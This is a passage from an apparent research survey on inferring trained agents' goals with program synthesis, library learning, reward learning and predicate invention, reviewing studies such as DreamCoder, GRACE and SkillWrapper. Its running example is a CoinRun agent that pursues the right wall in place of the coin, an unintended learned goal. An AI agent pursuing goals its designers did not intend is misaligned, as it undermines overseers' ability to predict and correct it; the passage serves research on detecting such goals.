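The designers of a language don't have to choose the tasks themselves. Ellis and colleagues gave DreamCoder five strings from each of 256 columns of data that a program had collected from the web, and the system had to infer the pattern behind each set. It learned to describe phone numbers, dates, times and amounts of money. From examples such as $5.70 and $2.80, it inferred a pattern that also generates $2.40, although nobody had told it about dollar amounts.

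The counterpart in goal inference would be a corpus of programs inferred from the behavior of many trained agents. Researchers could not then count that behavior again as evidence for a goal. Such a corpus would weaken the argument if the language could already describe the agents fairly briefly. In V2, for example, a search that found a few programs about walls could learn abstractions that make other programs about walls easier to find.

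But the search still has to express the new behavior in the old language, and a task it cannot solve adds nothing to the corpus. Zenkner and colleagues point out that if an algorithm solves too few tasks in the first round, it cannot find repetition in the solutions, even if many of the tasks share an abstraction.

In V1, outside data could even make the inference worse. If a hundred agents dodge enemies on their way to the right wall, they could add a hundred programs about avoiding enemies to the corpus and none about reaching the wall. Compression would then give avoidance a shorter name, and the researchers would become more confident of the wrong goal.

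### Structure that nobody named

Compression can extract abstractions that do not appear explicitly in the corpus. The `map` function that DreamCoder extracted, for example, also helps with tasks unlike the two programs it came from. A general abstraction like this spreads its benefit across many goals, including some that look quite different from the corpus.

A learned library can also produce new combinations. When Ellis and colleagues sampled random drawing programs from DreamCoder's initial language, most drew simple line segments. After twenty cycles of learning, the sampled programs drew elaborate figures that combined learned parts in ways that never occurred in the training tasks.

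Refactoring therefore weakens the conclusion, but how much depends on the variety of the corpus. `safely`, for example, lets only the object to touch vary. A broader abstraction would let both objects vary:

```
get-avoiding X Y = and eventually touch X always not touch Y
```

With `get-avoiding`, "touch the coin and never a key" would take three symbols instead of eight. Compression still selects `safely`, because `get-avoiding` needs a third symbol in each of its twelve uses. Those extra symbols add 38 bits to the corpus without making any existing program shorter. Refactoring cannot change this result, since every equivalent version of those twelve programs avoids only the enemy.

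Library learning can also leave out rare structures. Zenkner and colleagues accept an abstraction only if it occurs in at least two tasks, which is a sensible way to keep a library general. The same rule would exclude the 63 structures that occur only once in the games that Davidson and colleagues collected.

### Priors that keep the base grammar

Researchers can limit the effect on the prior by mixing the learned grammar with the original one:

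P(g) = ε × P_base(g) + (1 − ε) × P_library(g).

If ε is 1/2, no goal can become more than 1 bit longer than in the base language. The unusual goal then takes at most 31 bits after 24 abstractions, instead of 50. An adaptor grammar has a similar but weaker safeguard, because its chance of a fresh draw from the base grammar tends to shrink as draws accumulate.

Mixing protects the unusual goal from further losses but preserves most of the familiar goal's gain. With mixing, the familiar goal takes 13.7 bits after the first abstraction instead of 12.7, and its lead over the unusual goal falls from about 530,000 to 1 to about 125,000 to 1. At 2 bits per trajectory, researchers would need nine trajectories instead of ten to cancel that lead.

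A more effective remedy is to calculate the prior in the base language and use the library only to guide the search. The two ten-symbol goals have even odds again once the search has found both. This removes the third premise's effect on the prior, but not on the order of the search. It also restores the designers' original preferences, which may have been wrong.

The search order needs a separate correction. *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (2026) describes one for a system in which a language model writes candidate algorithms. The system usually emphasizes concepts that have worked well, but it also gives every newly discovered concept some chance of selection and favors concepts it has rarely explored. This keeps it from settling too early on one family of solutions, but it only helps concepts the system has already discovered.

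### Searches that reward variety

Quality-diversity search keeps the best candidate of each kind instead of the best candidates overall. Davidson and colleagues generated their games this way, keeping one program in each cell of an archive. A familiar goal can then displace only goals in its own cell, however short its program becomes. This contradicts the premise that a bounded search neglects all other goals, so it considerably weakens the conclusion that learned primitives tend to repeat favored goals.

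The definition of the cells still reflects some of the designers' preferences. Two goals that differ only in a way nobody thought to measure will compete for the same cell, and the one with the higher fitness score is kept. In this case, the fitness function favored games that raters found less creative.

The method that proposes new candidates also favors some over others. Many recent systems use a language model to vary existing programs, and *DEI* (2026) notes that each model has its own distribution over programs, shaped by its training data, architecture and alignment. Taking more samples from one model does not change its biases, but using several models could introduce different ones, to the extent that their training differs.

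A larger search budget only delays the problem. Dechter and colleagues' learner solved more polynomials when it examined more programs per round, but as a library keeps growing, goals that do not use it take more search to find. In the V1 example, the number of ten-symbol strings rises from about 1 billion to about 10¹⁵ once the language has 24 abstractions.

Dechter and colleagues suggest a different solution, based on how people sometimes notice that they are stuck, look for another class of concepts, and invent easier problems as stepping stones. Ellis and colleagues also see building agents that set their own problems as an important next step. A goal-inference system could similarly set aside the agents whose behavior it predicts badly and start a new library from them alone. This would help only if the language could express their goals.

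### Do people compress the past or the future?

None of these remedies changes what compression is for, which is to shorten programs that already exist. In the pattern-building study described earlier, Hernandez Cano and colleagues asked whether people choose abstractions for the tasks they expect instead. They score a set of saved patterns, or helpers, H on a collection of programs P by the code it saves:

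CU(H, P) = Σ |h| × (number of uses of h in P),

where |h| is the size of helper h and the sum runs over all the helpers. Retrospective compression chooses the helpers with the highest score on the programs so far. Prospective compression chooses those with the highest expected score on the whole series, including programs for tasks that have not yet arrived.

The participants built patterns on a 10 × 10 grid from six basic shapes and seven operations. In the first experiment, most of the 14 targets modified an earlier target, so it was enough to save finished patterns. The second experiment had 16 targets in groups of four. Each group combined a hidden component with a basic shape in the same four ways: adding the shape, subtracting it, keeping only the overlap, and adding it to the inverse of the component. The researchers chose the patterns so that no target made another in its group quicker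 to build. The useful pattern to save was the hidden component, which was never itself a target.

They compared people with six models:

| Model | What it saves | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No library | Nothing | Ran out of budget at target 7 in the first experiment and target 9 in the second |
| Greedy | Every finished pattern | Completed the first experiment, failed from target 9 in the second |
| Probabilistic | Randomly chosen steps | Failed the last four targets in the first experiment |
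| Retrospective compression | Steps that save the most code in past solutions | Completed both |
| Language model | Functions it considers useful | Completed both |
| Language model with history | The same, with past targets in view | Completed both |

Both language-model versions used GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting, with up to five attempts per target.

People built 92.4% of the targets correctly in the first experiment and 81.9% in the second. They took an average of 3.9 and 4.5 steps per target, while programs without helpers would have taken 8.6 and 9.6. Their number of steps stayed roughly constant as the targets became more complex.

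Hernandez Cano and colleagues mainly compared the quality of the helpers. They calculated how much the helpers that participants saved most often would shorten the code over the entire series, as well as the best choice in hindsight. In the first experiment, both people and retrospective compression came close to that best choice. In the second, people again came close and did better than retrospective compression. People outperformed both language-model versions in both experiments.

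This is good evidence that people do not choose helpers the way these models do, but weaker evidence that they look ahead. The study did not include a prospective model, so it is unknown how well one would match people's choices. The retrospective model could choose only among the steps of its own latest solution, so people may have had better candidates as well as better foresight. Pooling the helpers also filters out individual mistakes, so the result describes a group's shared library more than any one person's. The samples were small. The main text reports 30 people per experiment, while the appendix says exclusions left 26 and 25.

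People also tend to return to what they know. *Online library learning in human visual puzzle solving* (Zhao, Sansone and colleagues, 2026) describes a companion study with 14 targets of increasing difficulty. Helpers accounted for 21% of the steps on the first target and 87% on the last. People's solving times correlated closely with the number of programs a library-learning model had to search (r = 0.82), but not reliably with the length of the final program. The difficulty of a target therefore depended on what people had already learned to build with.

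Afterward, the participants could draw anything they liked, starting with an empty set of helpers. They often rebuilt the helpers they had used on the targets, although no task required it. This resembles the four-premise cycle and fits the order effects in the "magic egg" experiments. But the cycle was not complete, since 17 of the 30 participants created at least one new helper, and some used the familiar shapes to draw city skylines and flowers.

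### Rewarding abstractions for later usefulness

A partial machine counterpart to prospective compression already exists. Xu, Sordoni and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library*, present EvoLib, which gives a language model a library of reusable procedures and written lessons. The model attempts each new task several times with different items from the library in its prompt. EvoLib then calculates, for each item z,

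log(average score with z) − log(average score without z).

It averages this value over the tasks on which the model has used the item and adds it to a measure of the item's immediate usefulness. The total determines how often the model sees the item again, so an abstraction that was useful early on can appear less often if it stops helping. DreamCoder's compression objective, by contrast, counts only the code an abstraction saves.

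On 148 hard programming tasks, EvoLib raised GPT-4o's success rate from 29.7% to 40.8%. Choosing the best of several independent attempts reached 37.2% at the same cost. Xu and colleagues report that performance fell substantially when they removed the term for later usefulness.

EvoLib measures which abstractions continue to help on tasks from the same pool. It does not predict how tasks will change, so it would adapt to a new kind of task only after processing some examples. It also relies on the language model to judge its own solutions, an approach that Xu and colleagues expect to work best where checking an answer is easier than producing one. In goal inference, the corresponding score would be how well an abstraction helps predict the behavior of agents not used to build the library.

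### What foresight would change in goal inference

Considering future goals could reverse the choice between `safely` and `get-avoiding`. On the existing corpus, `safely` is better because it saves one more symbol per use. But suppose some future agents want to get one object while avoiding another, and a fraction f of them avoid something other than the enemy. For each agent in that fraction, `get-avoiding` saves five symbols that `safely` cannot, while for each of the rest it uses one more symbol than `safely`. It is therefore the better choice for future goals if more than one in six of these agents avoid something other than the enemy (5f > 1 − f).

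Researchers would have to estimate f before they knew the agents' goals. If they estimated it from the corpus, they would get zero, because all twelve programs avoid the enemy. The estimate would repeat the preference it was supposed to correct. Prospective compression avoids this problem only if the expectations come from a source other than the corpus.

Knowledge of how the agents were trained could suggest primitives. A researcher who knew that CoinRun's coin was always next to the right wall in training could expect some agents to pursue the wall, even without having seen one do so. In V2, this would be a reason to define `agent-in` and `blocked` in advance, which would shorten the wall goal from 125 bits to 41. A corpus of past goals might give no reason to define either.

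## Libraries learned from the behavior of agents

A corpus of past goals may contain nothing that resembles a new agent's goal. Researchers can instead learn a library from patterns that recur in records of what agents do. Several groups have tried this, but many of the resulting libraries contain behaviors rather than goals. A behavior program, such as "turn left at a wall", takes the agent's current observation and returns an action, while a goal program, such as "reach the exit", scores a whole trajectory.

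### DreamCoder on game-playing agents

In *Learning of Generalizable and Interpretable Knowledge in Grid-Based Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2023), Eberhardinger, Maucher and Maghsudi applied DreamCoder to neural network agents they had trained on three small grid games: a maze and simplified versions of the Atari games Asterix and Space Invaders. They recorded what the agents observed and did, cut the recordings into short excerpts, and gave these to DreamCoder as tasks. A program solved a task if it chose the same action as the agent at every step.

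The starting language contained the possible actions, the kinds of object in each game, integers for coordinates, and `if`, `and`, `or` and `not`. Programs could look up the object in any visible cell, compare it with another object, and compare the positions of two objects. In the maze, they could also test which way the agent was facing. Every program had to return an action.

The researchers started with three-step excerpts so that easy tasks came first, and lengthened them whenever the programs could imitate at least 10% of the data. This curriculum requires no knowledge of the game, but length is an imperfect measure of difficulty, since a long walk down a straight corridor is easier to imitate than a short series of turns.

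The researchers also replaced DreamCoder's search with CodeT5, a language model for code, and kept the library learning. This version learned more functions in every game:

| Game | Functions learned with DreamCoder's search | Functions learned with CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 17 | 27 |
| Asterix | 4 | 8 |
| Space Invaders | 15 | 23 |

The larger libraries were not better. DreamCoder's maze library had several layers, and one of its functions used seven earlier ones. The language model's library contained many functions that did nearly the same thing with different code. This library helped the language model in the maze but made it worse at both Atari games. In Space Invaders, the model used learned functions even when the original primitives would have given a simpler program.

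No method could imitate excerpts longer than about 50 steps, while complete trajectories had up to 1,000. Each excerpt could also have its own program, so the programs did not form a single explanation of the agent's behavior. Eberhardinger and colleagues warn that explanations based on excerpts can be wrong and consider those based on longer excerpts more reliable.

### What one learned function states

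One of DreamCoder's programs reproduces 24 consecutive steps in the maze, where the agent sees only a 5 × 5 area. The program is a single call to a learned function, `f5`, which is built from five earlier functions. In the steps that Eberhardinger and colleagues illustrate, it amounts to this:

```
if the cell ahead is empty and a certain distant cell is empty:
    if the cell beside the agent is empty, turn left
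    otherwise, go forward
otherwise:
    if the cell ahead is a wall, turn left
    otherwise, go forward
```

This is a rule for choosing actions. An agent that wants to reach the exit could follow it, but so could an agent that wants to explore as much of the maze as possible. When the agent faces one particular direction, the full program requires the distant cell to contain the exit instead of being empty. But this condition only affects whether the agent turns, and nothing in the program defines reaching the exit as success.

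Any such rule can be turned into a goal program that scores a trajectory by how many of its actions match the rule. However, every possible behavior then has its own goal, and that goal predicts nothing beyond what the rule already predicts. The goal "reach the exit" is more informative because, together with a planner, it predicts what the agent will do if someone blocks its usual corridor. It could also account for all 1,000 steps of a trajectory in a few symbols.

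Parts of a behavior library could still be useful for stating goals. In *Unveiling the Decision-Making Process in Reinforcement Learning with Genetic Programming*, Eberhardinger, Rupp and colleagues (2024) applied Stitch to programs that imitate a maze agent. One of the first five functions it extracted tests whether a wall is directly ahead. Another turns left if a given condition is true and otherwise goes forward. Together they express "turn left at a wall, otherwise go forward" in three symbols instead of nine.

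The wall test returns true or false, so a goal language could use it. Adding it to V1 would let V1 express the goal of facing a wall at some point. But the designers supplied both the lookup function and the wall symbol that would make this possible.

The 2024 study used genetic programming, which searches by repeatedly altering and recombining a population of programs. This method could imitate sequences twice as long as DreamCoder could. The library improved accuracy by almost 10% on short sequences and usually helped on sequences of up to 80 steps, but it did harm on longer ones. These results came from a version that restricted the number and size of learned functions. With no limit on their number, the search failed to reach even 45 steps.

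Eberhardinger and colleagues suspect that too many functions give the search shortcuts to mediocre solutions it cannot escape. They also suggest that functions learned from short sequences may have explained those sequences wrongly and so been no use later. The logic learner that got stuck after half of its tasks had a similar problem, which taking the corpus from an agent's own behavior evidently does not prevent.

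### Scripts and procedures

Behavior programs may be the better model when an agent follows a routine. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that people often predict each other from simple scripts, such as waiting for a green light and then crossing, without considering goals. In the paper's method, a language model writes Python programs that might explain an agent's past actions, and Bayes' rule weights each program. The method predicted actions up to 50% more accurately than competing methods, including one that infers beliefs and goals.

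However, some of these scripts contain goals. One of the ten agents that Jha and colleagues wrote for their experiments uses a path planner to find all the green blocks. A program that calls a planner with a target states a goal by naming that target. If the maze language had included a planner, compression could have extracted recurring targets as well as rules for turning. (*RevengeBench*, by Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026), also tests the recovery of behavior programs.)

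More recent libraries of behaviors come from language-model agents. In *Learning Reusable Agent Subroutines from Experience*, Lei, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected the steps these agents took on tasks such as solving murder mysteries. A language model labeled each step, for example as "checking an alibi", and wrote a reusable procedure for each common label. Across five tasks, the procedures raised the average accuracy of DeepSeek-V3 from 38.8% to 67.4% and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 68.2% to 77.7%.

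These gains are in how well the agents solve problems that people set for them. Lei and colleagues kept only runs with correct final answers, which makes sense for teaching useful procedures. For goal inference, the same filter would discard runs in which an agent pursues a different goal and fails the task. In CoinRun, it would remove the runs in which the agent goes past a misplaced coin and keep those in which the coin is at the wall.

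### Reward code from demonstrations

*GRACE*, by Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), comes closer to learning a library of goals, because its programs return rewards. It starts with expert demonstrations and trajectories from an agent that acts at random. A language model writes several reward functions in Python, each of which maps a state to a number. A function has high fitness if it gives high values to the expert's states and low values to the others. The model then repeatedly rewrites the more promising functions, using examples of states they score wrongly, and the method keeps the fittest versions.

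Sapora and colleagues tested this on 20 levels of BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent follows instructions such as going to a red ball. With eight demonstrations per task, the evolved rewards correctly separated the expert's states from the others on new data. The researchers also evolved a single reward function for many tasks. Agents trained on it completed 92% of the tasks, compared with 95% for agents trained on the true rewards.

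This multi-task reward function came to include its own library of modules. In the early generations, the language model created many new modules. After generation 10, it created far fewer and mostly reused existing ones. One module, `Goal`, summarizes a set of goals. The program rarely called it until the model reorganized the code at generation 30, then called it heavily. A function that finds the agent's position appeared at least five more times after its introduction.

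One would expect this pattern from a maturing library, but the counts alone do not show that reuse improved the rewards. The number of new modules might have dropped only because the tasks had a lot in common and the existing modules already covered them.

The designers of BabyAI had also specified these goals in advance. The demonstrations came from the BabyAI-Bot, a program written to solve the levels. One of the evolved reward programs contains lists of object types and colors, and a function that reads the target from the level's written instruction. The program stops with an error if the instruction does not name a target, so a module like this organizes goals that people have already put into words.

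The demonstrations also helped identify successful states. BabyAI ends an episode when the agent completes its task, so Sapora and colleagues treated only the last state of each demonstration as a success. Someone studying an agent with an unknown goal would not know which states to mark as successes. Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues (2026) make a related objection in *WATERFALL*, describing expert demonstrations as privileged information about the task.

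Three of the levels were new, so that the language model could not have seen them in training. In one, the agent must open the door whose color matches a key. Agents trained on GRACE's reward did this 35% of the time, compared with 79% for agents trained on the true reward. In the other two, the agent must place an object between two others or sort balls into rooms. These levels reveal little about the quality of GRACE's rewards, because even agents trained on the true rewards placed the object correctly only 9% of the time and never sorted the balls. All three levels use BabyAI's usual objects and colors, so they test new combinations of existing vocabulary.

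GRACE's mistakes are more relevant to inferring unknown goals. For a task that requires opening two doors in a certain order, it often proposed a reward that ignored the order. For the sorting task, it sometimes rewarded the agent for picking up and dropping both balls, wherever they ended up. An agent that does the intended task also satisfies these simpler goals, just as an agent that reaches the coin in CoinRun's training levels satisfies both "touch the coin" and "reach the right wall".

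Sapora and colleagues say that a suitable counterexample easily fixes such errors, but a person has to know the correct goal to choose one by hand. Their alternative is to train an agent on the proposed reward and treat all of its runs as negative examples. This doesn't require knowing the correct goal, but it mislabels any run in which the agent achieves it.

GRACE also worked in simulated robotics tasks, where the state is a list of unlabeled numbers instead of named objects. For a one-legged hopping robot, GRACE produced a reward that gave bonuses for negative values of the first two numbers and positive values of the sixth, because the expert's states usually had these properties. Agents trained on GRACE's rewards for this robot achieved an average return of 2,143, close to the 2,212 of agents trained on the true reward.

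No designer had named these conditions as a goal. They work well as a reward, but they describe the states the expert was usually in. A reader could not tell from them that the robot was supposed to hop forward.

In all of these tasks, the modules made rewards easier to find but did not make new ones expressible, since Python can already express any computable reward. The same is true of *MLREF*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), which maintains a permanent collection of reward modules and combines them in weighted sums. On average, it outperformed the best earlier methods by 25.2% in locomotion and 6.6% in manipulation. But its language model writes the modules from the environment's code, the results of training and a description of the task, so *MLREF* does not infer a goal from behavior.

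### Events in simulated physics

A goal language also needs ways to describe events. In *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, Memery and Subr (2026) learned programs that detect events such as a bounce or a collision in recordings of simulated physics. They used two kinds of puzzle and a game of pool, with 12 labels for each. People supplied the labels in one version, and a language model suggested them from example recordings in the other.

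For each label, a language model evolves a Python program that reports when the event occurs. The fitness of a candidate is

ρ + η − length penalty − time penalty.

Here, ρ measures whether recordings with similar object movements also get similar annotations. η is a novelty score that is higher when the candidate's detections differ from those of the existing library. The penalties discourage long and slow programs. The final library combines detectors from ten separate runs.

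A second language model can then write reward programs that combine these events with `AND`, `NOT` and `AFTER`, count them, or check whether an object is near a given point. In one example, the request is to pot the 9-ball in the lower left pocket without touching a cushion. The resulting program requires the 9-ball to go into that pocket and forbids rebounds. It also requires the cue ball to curve around another ball and finish near a chosen spot, neither of which the request mentioned.

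Unlike `safely`, these detectors let the language that uses them express new goals. The bounce detector checks whether an object's vertical motion changes from falling to rising. The reward language has no operation for speed, so without the detector it could at best list positions at particular times. A similar system might have supplied the atom that V1 lacks if someone had thought to give it the label "reaches the right wall".

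The detectors also improved a language model's performance. When the model received annotated events as feedback on its attempts at pool, its success rate rose from 46% with images alone to 81% with the human labels and 80% with the language model's labels. In the harder of the two puzzle environments, it rose from 13% to 22% with either set of labels.

Neither these results nor the fitness formula shows that a detector matches its label. Memery and Subr adjust the combined library by checking whether a language model can match its descriptions to the right recordings, but they caution that a high fitness score does not guarantee a valid detector. For one puzzle, the language model's labels include "rest position", "rest state" and "settling state", which look more like three names for one idea than three new concepts.

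The novelty score would not reliably identify a missing goal either, because it compares when detectors respond rather than what they detect. In CoinRun's training levels, the agent touches the coin and reaches the right wall at almost the same moment. If the library already had a detector for touching the coin, a detector for reaching the wall would get a low novelty score. In recordings where the coin is placed away from the wall, the two detectors would respond at different times, and the score could distinguish them.

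A recording of physics shows what happened to the objects but not what anyone was trying to achieve. The same rebound might be the purpose of a shot, a means of reaching a pocket, or an accident. This ambiguity doesn't arise for Memery and Subr's reward programs, because a person first states each goal in words.

### Goals that nobody had stated

None of these studies recovered a goal that an agent had acquired against its designers' intentions. Where they used goals at all, the goals came from people:

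| Study | What the library contains | Where the goals came from |
|---|---|---|
| Eberhardinger and colleagues | Rules for action and tests of the view | The games' rewards; the programs state no goal |
| Lei and colleagues | Procedures for solving problems | Tasks with known answers |
| Sapora and colleagues | Parts of reward functions | Tasks with known solutions |
| Liu and colleagues | Parts of reward functions | Descriptions of the tasks |
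| Memery and Subr | Detectors of physical events | Requests in plain English |

There is therefore good evidence that recurring behavior can yield reusable code, and that language models can write rewards for familiar kinds of task. There is much less evidence about unconceived goals. GRACE is the most promising of these methods for finding such goals, because it needs only examples of behavior and a language that can express tests of the whole state.

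Researchers could apply the method to the CoinRun agent by using the agent's runs as demonstrations. On the training levels, a reward for touching the coin would fit the runs as well as a reward for reaching the wall at the end of the level, and the language model might well propose the coin reward first. On levels where the coin is somewhere else, the coin reward would give low values to the places where the agent's runs end. The language model would receive these low values as errors to correct, and a reward for reaching the wall would be an obvious replacement.

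That would be a success, since nobody would have had to name the goal in advance. But it would depend on the language model already having a concept of a wall or the end of a level. If no familiar concept described the goal, the method would have to build a new test from the observations, as it did with the hopping robot's unlabeled numbers, and someone would still have to work out what the test meant.

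## Inventing predicates and features when the vocabulary fails

A system can enlarge a goal language by building a new test directly from observations, without abbreviating any existing code. Building the test is called predicate invention if the test returns true or false, as "the agent is at the right wall" would for V1. If the test returns a number, such as a distance, researchers usually call it a feature.

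Invention takes four steps:

1. Detect that no hypothesis in the current language explains the data.
2. Propose a new test.
3. Ground the test, which means connecting it to observations so that a computer can evaluate it in any state.
4. Keep the test only if it improves the explanation.

Methods differ most in where the content of the new test comes from.

### Recombining supplied features

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning encountered this problem early. If an expert cares about something outside the known features, no set of weights on those features will explain the expert's behavior. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) treats this as a separate problem, in which the algorithm must find the missing features as well as the reward.

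An algorithm called MMPBoost uses its own errors to learn new features. It fits a reward that is a weighted sum of the supplied features, then computes the best path under that reward. A difference between this path and the expert's indicates that a feature is missing, so MMPBoost trains a classifier to distinguish the states on the two paths and adds the classifier's output as a new feature.

*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) introduced FIRL, which needed 21 features where Choi and Kim later needed four. FIRL starts with a large collection of component features and joins the relevant ones with logical operations such as "and". Levine and colleagues tested it on a simulated highway with two kinds of expert, a lawful driver who does not speed in the right lane and an outlaw who does not speed near police cars.

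FIRL's error rate in predicting the lawful driver was 22.9%, and MMPBoost's was 27.2%. MMPBoost did no better than the same algorithm without new features (27.0%) because the many irrelevant features overwhelmed it. Levine and colleagues then started MMPBoost with a single feature for speed, which they knew to be relevant. The resulting policy matched the lawful driver's average speed exactly but still sometimes sped in the right lane. A learner with invented features can thus reproduce an expert's average behavior without capturing what the expert cares about.

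FIRL defines its features in terms of the supplied components and adds no atoms. Levine and colleagues note that a learned reward carries over to any new environment where those components are well defined. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that all methods of this kind, including the Indian buffet process, work only if the supplied features can express the reward.

Newer methods build features from the variables that describe the state. Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, form polynomials from these variables and select those that correlate best with the probability of a trajectory. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) also builds a reward from a few nonlinear functions of the state, without a prior list of relevant features. Such a method could find "close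 to the right wall" if the positions of the agent and the wall were among its variables. But researchers still choose the family of formulas in advance.

### Asking a person to demonstrate what is missing

A person who knows which feature is missing can teach it, even if no list or formula includes it. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2021) gives the example of a robot arm that carries a cup over a laptop until someone pushes the arm aside. If the robot can measure only its height above the table and whether the cup is upright, neither feature explains the push.

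The robot computes the likelihood of the push with the same exponential formula used for goal programs, taking a weighted sum of the known features as the score. For goal programs, β measured the agent's reliability. Bobu and colleagues treat it as the robot's confidence that its features can explain what the person does. If some set of weights makes the push look sensible, the estimate of β is high, and the robot only adjusts its weights. If the push looks random under every set of weights, the estimate falls below a threshold and the robot asks for help.

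The person then provides feature traces. For the laptop, a trace starts with the arm directly above it, where the missing feature is strong, and moves away until the distance is comfortable. Every state in a trace should have a higher value of the feature than all later states. A neural network φ learns the feature from these comparisons, using the formula

P(s has more of the feature than s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))).

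The formula allows for some mistakes in the traces. Additional comparisons train the network to assign about the same value to all the starting points, and likewise to all the end points. Ten traces of 39 states each, the average length in the experiments, provide 7,500 comparisons. The robot adds the new feature with a weight of zero, returns to the push it could not explain, and updates the weights again.

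On a real robot arm, a neural network learned most of six features well from an expert's traces. It learned only the general shape of the hardest feature, which penalized both hitting two objects and passing between them. Bobu and colleagues then set three tasks with one feature missing and compared their method with a neural network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations. The rewards built from traces were closer to the true ones for every amount of data tested, even though the demonstrations contained more states.

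In the user study, twelve people with technical backgrounds moved a simulated arm with a cursor and gave ten traces for each of three features. The learned features were much better than untrained networks and not significantly worse than those learned from expert traces (p = 0.096), but with only twelve people, this is weak evidence that the two are equally good. Rewards built on the users' features were more accurate than those from the comparison method, which was given expert demonstrations on the real arm.

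The researchers told participants which features to teach, so the study did not test whether people can identify a missing feature themselves. It also did not measure how reliably a low β indicates one. Bobu and colleagues add that people may not know how to teach some abstract features, such as comfort.

Traces work well because each isolates one feature, whereas a demonstration usually has several explanations. The journal version, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), gives the example of someone who keeps a cup away from a laptop but may also happen to hold it upright or move it along a curve. CoinRun's training levels have the same ambiguity, but a researcher cannot resolve it by asking the agent for traces.

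### Inventing a predicate when outcomes contradict the model

A robot can also find out that its vocabulary is inadequate by trying things. *SkillWrapper*, by Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues (2025), presents a system that starts with no predicates. The robot has a set of skills, such as stacking one object on another, and can observe whether each attempt succeeds. SkillWrapper learns which predicates must be true before a skill can work and which ones the skill changes.

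It invents a new predicate only when it finds one successful and one failed attempt at the same skill that meet either of these conditions:

- **Same prediction:** the current rules predicted success in both cases.
- **Same effect:** the same predicates changed in both cases.

Suppose a robot stacks a cup on an empty block, then fails to stack one on a block that already has something on it. With no predicates, the two situations have the same description, so SkillWrapper shows the pair to a language model that can read images (GPT-5 in the experiments). The model might propose the predicate "nothing is on top of the block". It then judges from images whether the predicate is true in each of the other states.

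To score a candidate, SkillWrapper relearns its rules with the new predicate and checks them against every attempt so far. Each successful attempt should meet the requirements of at least one rule, and no failed attempt should meet those of any rule. The system scores effects in a similar way and keeps the candidate if the total exceeds a threshold. A predicate that distinguishes the original pair only because of the lighting would probably score badly.

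Yang and colleagues prove that once no contradictory pairs remain, the rules agree with the outcome of every observed attempt. For new attempts, they prove only that errors become rare as the data grow, and this proof assumes that the language model always judges the predicates correctly.

They tested the system on 50 problems in a simulated kitchen, ten of which were impossible:

| Method | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved | Impossible problems recognized |
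|---|---|---|---|
| Rules written by an expert | 81.0% | 58.1% | 100% |
| SkillWrapper | 74.0% | 40.0% | 100% |
| Rules learned with the simulator's own predicates | 79.0% | 22.0% | 42.0% |
| GPT-5 invents predicates in batches from all the images | 23.3% | 1.7% | 63.3% |
| SkillWrapper with randomly chosen attempts | 4.0% | 0% | 100% |

The language model did much better when it had a specific contradiction to explain than when it simply saw all the images. The choice of attempts was even more important. SkillWrapper prefers sequences of skills that it expects to include both successes and failures, and pairs of consecutive skills that it has rarely tried. With random attempts, it learned almost nothing useful. (It presumably recognized every impossible problem because it rarely found a plan for anything.)

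The simulator's predicates could already describe every state unambiguously, yet SkillWrapper's invented predicates led to better results on the hard problems. At least part of the benefit therefore came from making good rules easier to learn, as an abstraction does, rather than from making it possible to express new distinctions.

On a real robot arm, SkillWrapper solved 76.7% of problems in the environments where it had trained, compared with 66.7% for the expert's rules. But it recognized only two-thirds of the impossible problems.

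### Proposing first and selecting afterward

SkillWrapper proposes a predicate only after finding a contradiction, but other systems propose many predicates and use data to reject the bad ones. *ExoPredicator* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) applies this second approach to processes that continue without the robot, such as water heating or dominoes falling. The system starts with one or two demonstrations and a few basic predicates, such as whether the robot is holding an object. It then alternates between attempting tasks and revising its model.

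In each round, a language model proposes predicates based on the recordings so far. Each predicate is a short Python program that can ask a vision-language model about the camera image. The system looks for the set of predicates Ψ with the highest value of

P(data | model using Ψ) × P(model using Ψ) × P(Ψ).

The last two factors favor simpler models and fewer predicates. This is the same kind of trade-off as in compression. The system starts with an empty set and adds predicates one at a time.

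After at most three rounds, ExoPredicator solved nearly all new tasks in three simulated environments and more than 80% in two others. One of its failures came in a task where the robot has to boil water without spilling any. The system learned that water spills when nothing is under the tap, but not that it also spills when the jug under the tap is full. A goal language could end up with an incomplete goal in the same way if the search stopped after finding a new test that explained only some of the unexpected behavior.

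In *ExoPredicator*, a vision-language model judges whether a predicate is true. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* that such judgments are unreliable in cluttered scenes. In their system, UniPred, the language model proposes only which actions make the predicate true, which make it false and which leave it unchanged. "Holding something", for example, becomes true when the robot picks up a toy and false when it puts the toy in a box.

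UniPred then trains a neural classifier, without human labels, to find a property of the scene that changes in this way. If the pattern is wrong, the classifier's error usually stays high. The language model uses this error to revise its proposal. With only one round of proposals, average success on new tasks in four simulated domains fell from 94.2% to 25.0%.

A comparison with an earlier system, Pix2Pred, suggests that grounding predicates can be harder than proposing them. Wang and colleagues gave Pix2Pred a correct set of predicates, so it only had to judge from photographs which ones were true. It produced workable plans for 33.3% of new table-cleaning tasks and 18.0% of new retrieval tasks. When they also supplied some of the correct judgments, these figures rose to 73.3% and 87.3%. UniPred reached 92.0% and 98.0% with predicates it had invented. Pix2Pred used GPT-4o, a model from 2024,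 so a current model would probably make fewer errors.

UniPred also distinguishes basic predicates from derived ones. A classifier directly evaluates basic predicates, such as "this toy is on the table", and the system computes derived predicates, such as "no toy is on the table", from the basic ones. Only the basic predicates are atoms, but the robot needs the derived one in this example to determine when it may wipe the table.

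The four methods handle the steps of invention differently:

| Method | Sign that a test is missing | Source of the proposal | Source of the test's values | Reason to keep the test |
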